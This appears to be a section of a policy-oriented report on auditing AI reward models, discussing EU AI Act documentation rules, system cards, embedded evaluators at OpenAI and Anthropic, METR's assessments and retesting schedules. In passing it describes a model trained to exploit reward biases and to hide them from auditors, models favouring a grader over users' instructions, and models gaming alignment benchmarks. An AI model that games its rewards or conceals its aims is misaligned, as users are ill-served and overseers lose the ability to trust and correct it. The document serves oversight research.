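The teams in Anthropic's game audited the trained model, not a reward model. An auditor who examined the reward model first would have had an easier job, because nobody had trained the reward model to conceal anything.

In the replica, the reward was a count of exploited biases. An auditor could have added chocolate to a recipe, scored it again and seen the reward rise. One of the 52 biases was a very low score for any answer admitting that flawed training might affect a model's behaviour. An auditor who found that penalty before training would have had good reason to distrust what the trained model later wrote about itself.

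A real reward model would be harder to audit, because a small bonus for chocolate would be mixed in with many sensible preferences. The auditor would also have to think of testing for chocolate, or find the bonus with an automated search like Wang and colleagues'.

A complete list of what training rewarded would have missed some of the biases the model exploited. Sheshadri and colleagues removed every example involving five of the biases from the reward-based training, but the model still exploited those five because the documents it was trained on described them. To predict the policy's behaviour, an auditor needs its other training data as well as the reward model, and someone still has to test the policy afterwards.

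Researchers planted the hidden aim in that experiment, but something similar can arise in ordinary training. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming against their developers, describes joint work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). As reinforcement learning went on, the models increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions.

### What EU law makes developers write down

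The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists the required contents, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A policy trained by reinforcement learning is designed to optimise its reward, so on a natural reading the developer has to describe the reward.

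The level of detail required is unclear. Annex XI also covers the source and selection of training data, which could include raters' comparisons, and methods for detecting bias in that data. It does not specifically require the reward model's known biases or any test of it, and the information need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A scalar reward model probably doesn't need separate documentation, because the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a scalar reward model only returns numbers.

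Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories to its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commit to drawing up this documentation and keeping it up to date. The standard form includes a sample description of a training process in which the developer trains the model first to predict the next word and then on human preferences to align it with human values. A developer could give a similar answer without disclosing anything useful about its reward model. US guidance from 2011 set a much higher standard for banks, which should document a model in enough detail for a stranger to understand it.

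Under Annex XI, developers of the largest models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have further duties. These duties include describing how they evaluated the model and, where applicable, its adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. The code covers them in a separate chapter on safety and security. These descriptions could give a regulator more information, but they still concern the policy.

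According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, developers must give the file on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies building products on the model receive a separate, narrower set of information, and independent researchers have no right to either.

The documentation duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, it is too early to tell whether regulators will accept a sentence about human preferences or ask to see the reward model.

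### What developers publish

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain some information about rewards. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5 card that it had used sycophancy scores as a reward signal, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 described the tasks that rewarded guessing passwords. In both cases the developer chose which signals or faults to describe. Neither card comes with the preference data or a way to score an answer, so an outsider can't check whether the same reward has other faults.

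Anyone can download and examine an open reward model, which is how outsiders found Skywork V2's odd biases. Some developers of preference datasets also release the raters' judgements. For example, the HelpSteer2 grades made it possible to check ArmoRM's labels.

A release should also state the reward model's intended use. A reward model can work well for one policy but not another, so its developers should name the policies and kinds of prompts they have tested it on.

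Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed a fuller record in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A reward report describes what a system is meant to optimise, why its designers chose that goal, whom it may affect and how they will tell whether the system is working. The designers update the report whenever they change the system, recording what they expected and what happened. Gilbert and colleagues illustrated the idea with Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot.

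Model documentation usually describes one finished version, whereas a reward report would record how the goal changed over time. A reward report for GPT-4o would have given OpenAI's reviewers the written purposes they lacked in April 2025. But OpenAI would still have written it, so it would have been useful to an auditor mainly as a list of claims to test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing a model only shortly before release is too late, because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it and much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures. Apollo proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees. The argument applies even more strongly to reward models, whose faults exist before there is a trained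 policy to test.

Anthropic had already promised stronger outside assessment. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and no equity in the company they assess.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations that would examine its models. The terms below come from their announcements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from extracts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

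| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, its training transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
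| Goodfire | The model's internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's question about what training encourages comes closest to an audit of the reward. OpenAI's description of the access it offers lists source code, training data and saved versions of models, but doesn't mention reward models by name. If Apollo can see only the rewards that answers received in training, it can look for patterns in them, but to test whether a particular feature caused a high reward, it would need to use the reward model to score its own versions of those answers with only that feature changed.

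OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The access has already caused a dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.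 Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Upstart's monitor at least had a contract to cite in a disagreement about access.

Some researchers think talk of auditing is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be open, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

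This objection applies less to some parts of a reward model audit. A developer could claim that padding adds no more than 0.1 to the reward on a stated set of prompts, and an auditor with access could disprove the claim if it were false. But nobody knows how to verify that a reward model will never encourage a policy to deceive its developers.

### What METR could see and publish

METR published two assessments of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent weeks inside the company. The staffing details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*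 (2026).

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
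| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Even the lighter review added to the public evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because Anthropic had shown that they were well aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

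In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models. The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they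 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Such heavy redaction is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. An audit of a reward model would fall somewhere between these cases. Competitors would gain little from learning that flattery adds 0.9 to a reward, but a good deal more from seeing the comparisons used to train the reward model or the exact weight of each signal.

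Neither assessment audited a reward model. METR's November data did include measurements from reinforcement learning, according to the METR summary quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR used them to study the pace of progress, not what the rewards encouraged. The example shows only that a developer can let outsiders see sensitive training information without making it public.

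### Trade secrets

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, because it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons apply to a reward model. A competitor with a copy could use it to train a similar chatbot, and an attacker could study it for weaknesses that a policy had learned.

Giving copies to auditors would increase the risk of a leak. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses.

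The reward model can stay on the developer's computers while the auditor submits test answers and receives the scores, so the auditor doesn't need a copy. The auditor can work on site for tests that use the model's internal activity. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same principle to the trade secrets behind credit scores.

During on-site testing, a developer could mistakenly or dishonestly have the auditor test a different reward model from the one used in training. The auditor can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's file (a short code that changes if the file changes) and checking it against the records of the training run. Restrictions can also slow the work, as Upstart's monitor found.

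Confidential access therefore answers most of the secrecy objection, but the public still has to rely on the auditor. The auditor should at least be able to publish which tests it ran, which it could not run, and whether the developer removed anything important.

### Speed and repeated retraining

An 11-week assessment before every training run would be impractical, but most of the work in testing a reward model has to be done only once. Suppose an auditor prepares 1,000 pairs of answers for each of ten features, and the two answers in each pair differ only in that feature. That is 20,000 answers to score. Writing and checking the pairs may take weeks, but scoring them again after the developer retrains the reward model is a routine computing job.

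Tests that need people are slower, since somebody has to judge the answers from a trial policy. Developers could reserve those tests for larger changes:

| Change to the reward | Possible review |
|---|---|
| More training data of the same kind | Score the prepared pairs again |
| A new signal or different weights | Test the new weighted sum and search for unlisted biases |
| A new kind of task or a much stronger policy | Run a short trial and have people judge the answers |

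Banks make a similar distinction when they validate material changes to a model, but it is hard to decide which changes are material. OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal might have looked like a minor addition, so it is safer to fix the categories in advance than to let the team that wants to start training classify its own change.

Developers also sometimes accept delays. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents. A few days of testing is a short delay by comparison, although a developer that fears losing ground to a competitor may disagree.

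Some developers retrain the reward model repeatedly during a single run, as the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the original data. Approving only the first version then has limited value. Automated retesting can cover later versions, but false alarms need some care. Testing ten features after each of 20 retrainings at a 5% threshold would produce about ten false alarms even if nothing had gone wrong. The training run should pause only if an effect passes that threshold and also exceeds a size limit set beforehand. A second set of pairs should then confirm the effect.

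The auditor also has to keep some pairs secret and replace them from time to time. Otherwise the developer may train reward models that pass the test without fixing the wider problem.

Retesting works least well when the policy grades its own answers, as in DeepSeek-V4, because each training step may change the grader. An auditor could test the grader on the prepared pairs at regular intervals, and the developer could return to the last acceptable version if the grader exceeded a limit. Testing more often would waste less training after a failed test but require more computing. The auditor would also need to make new pairs from the policy's recent output, because the old ones would become less relevant as its answers changed.
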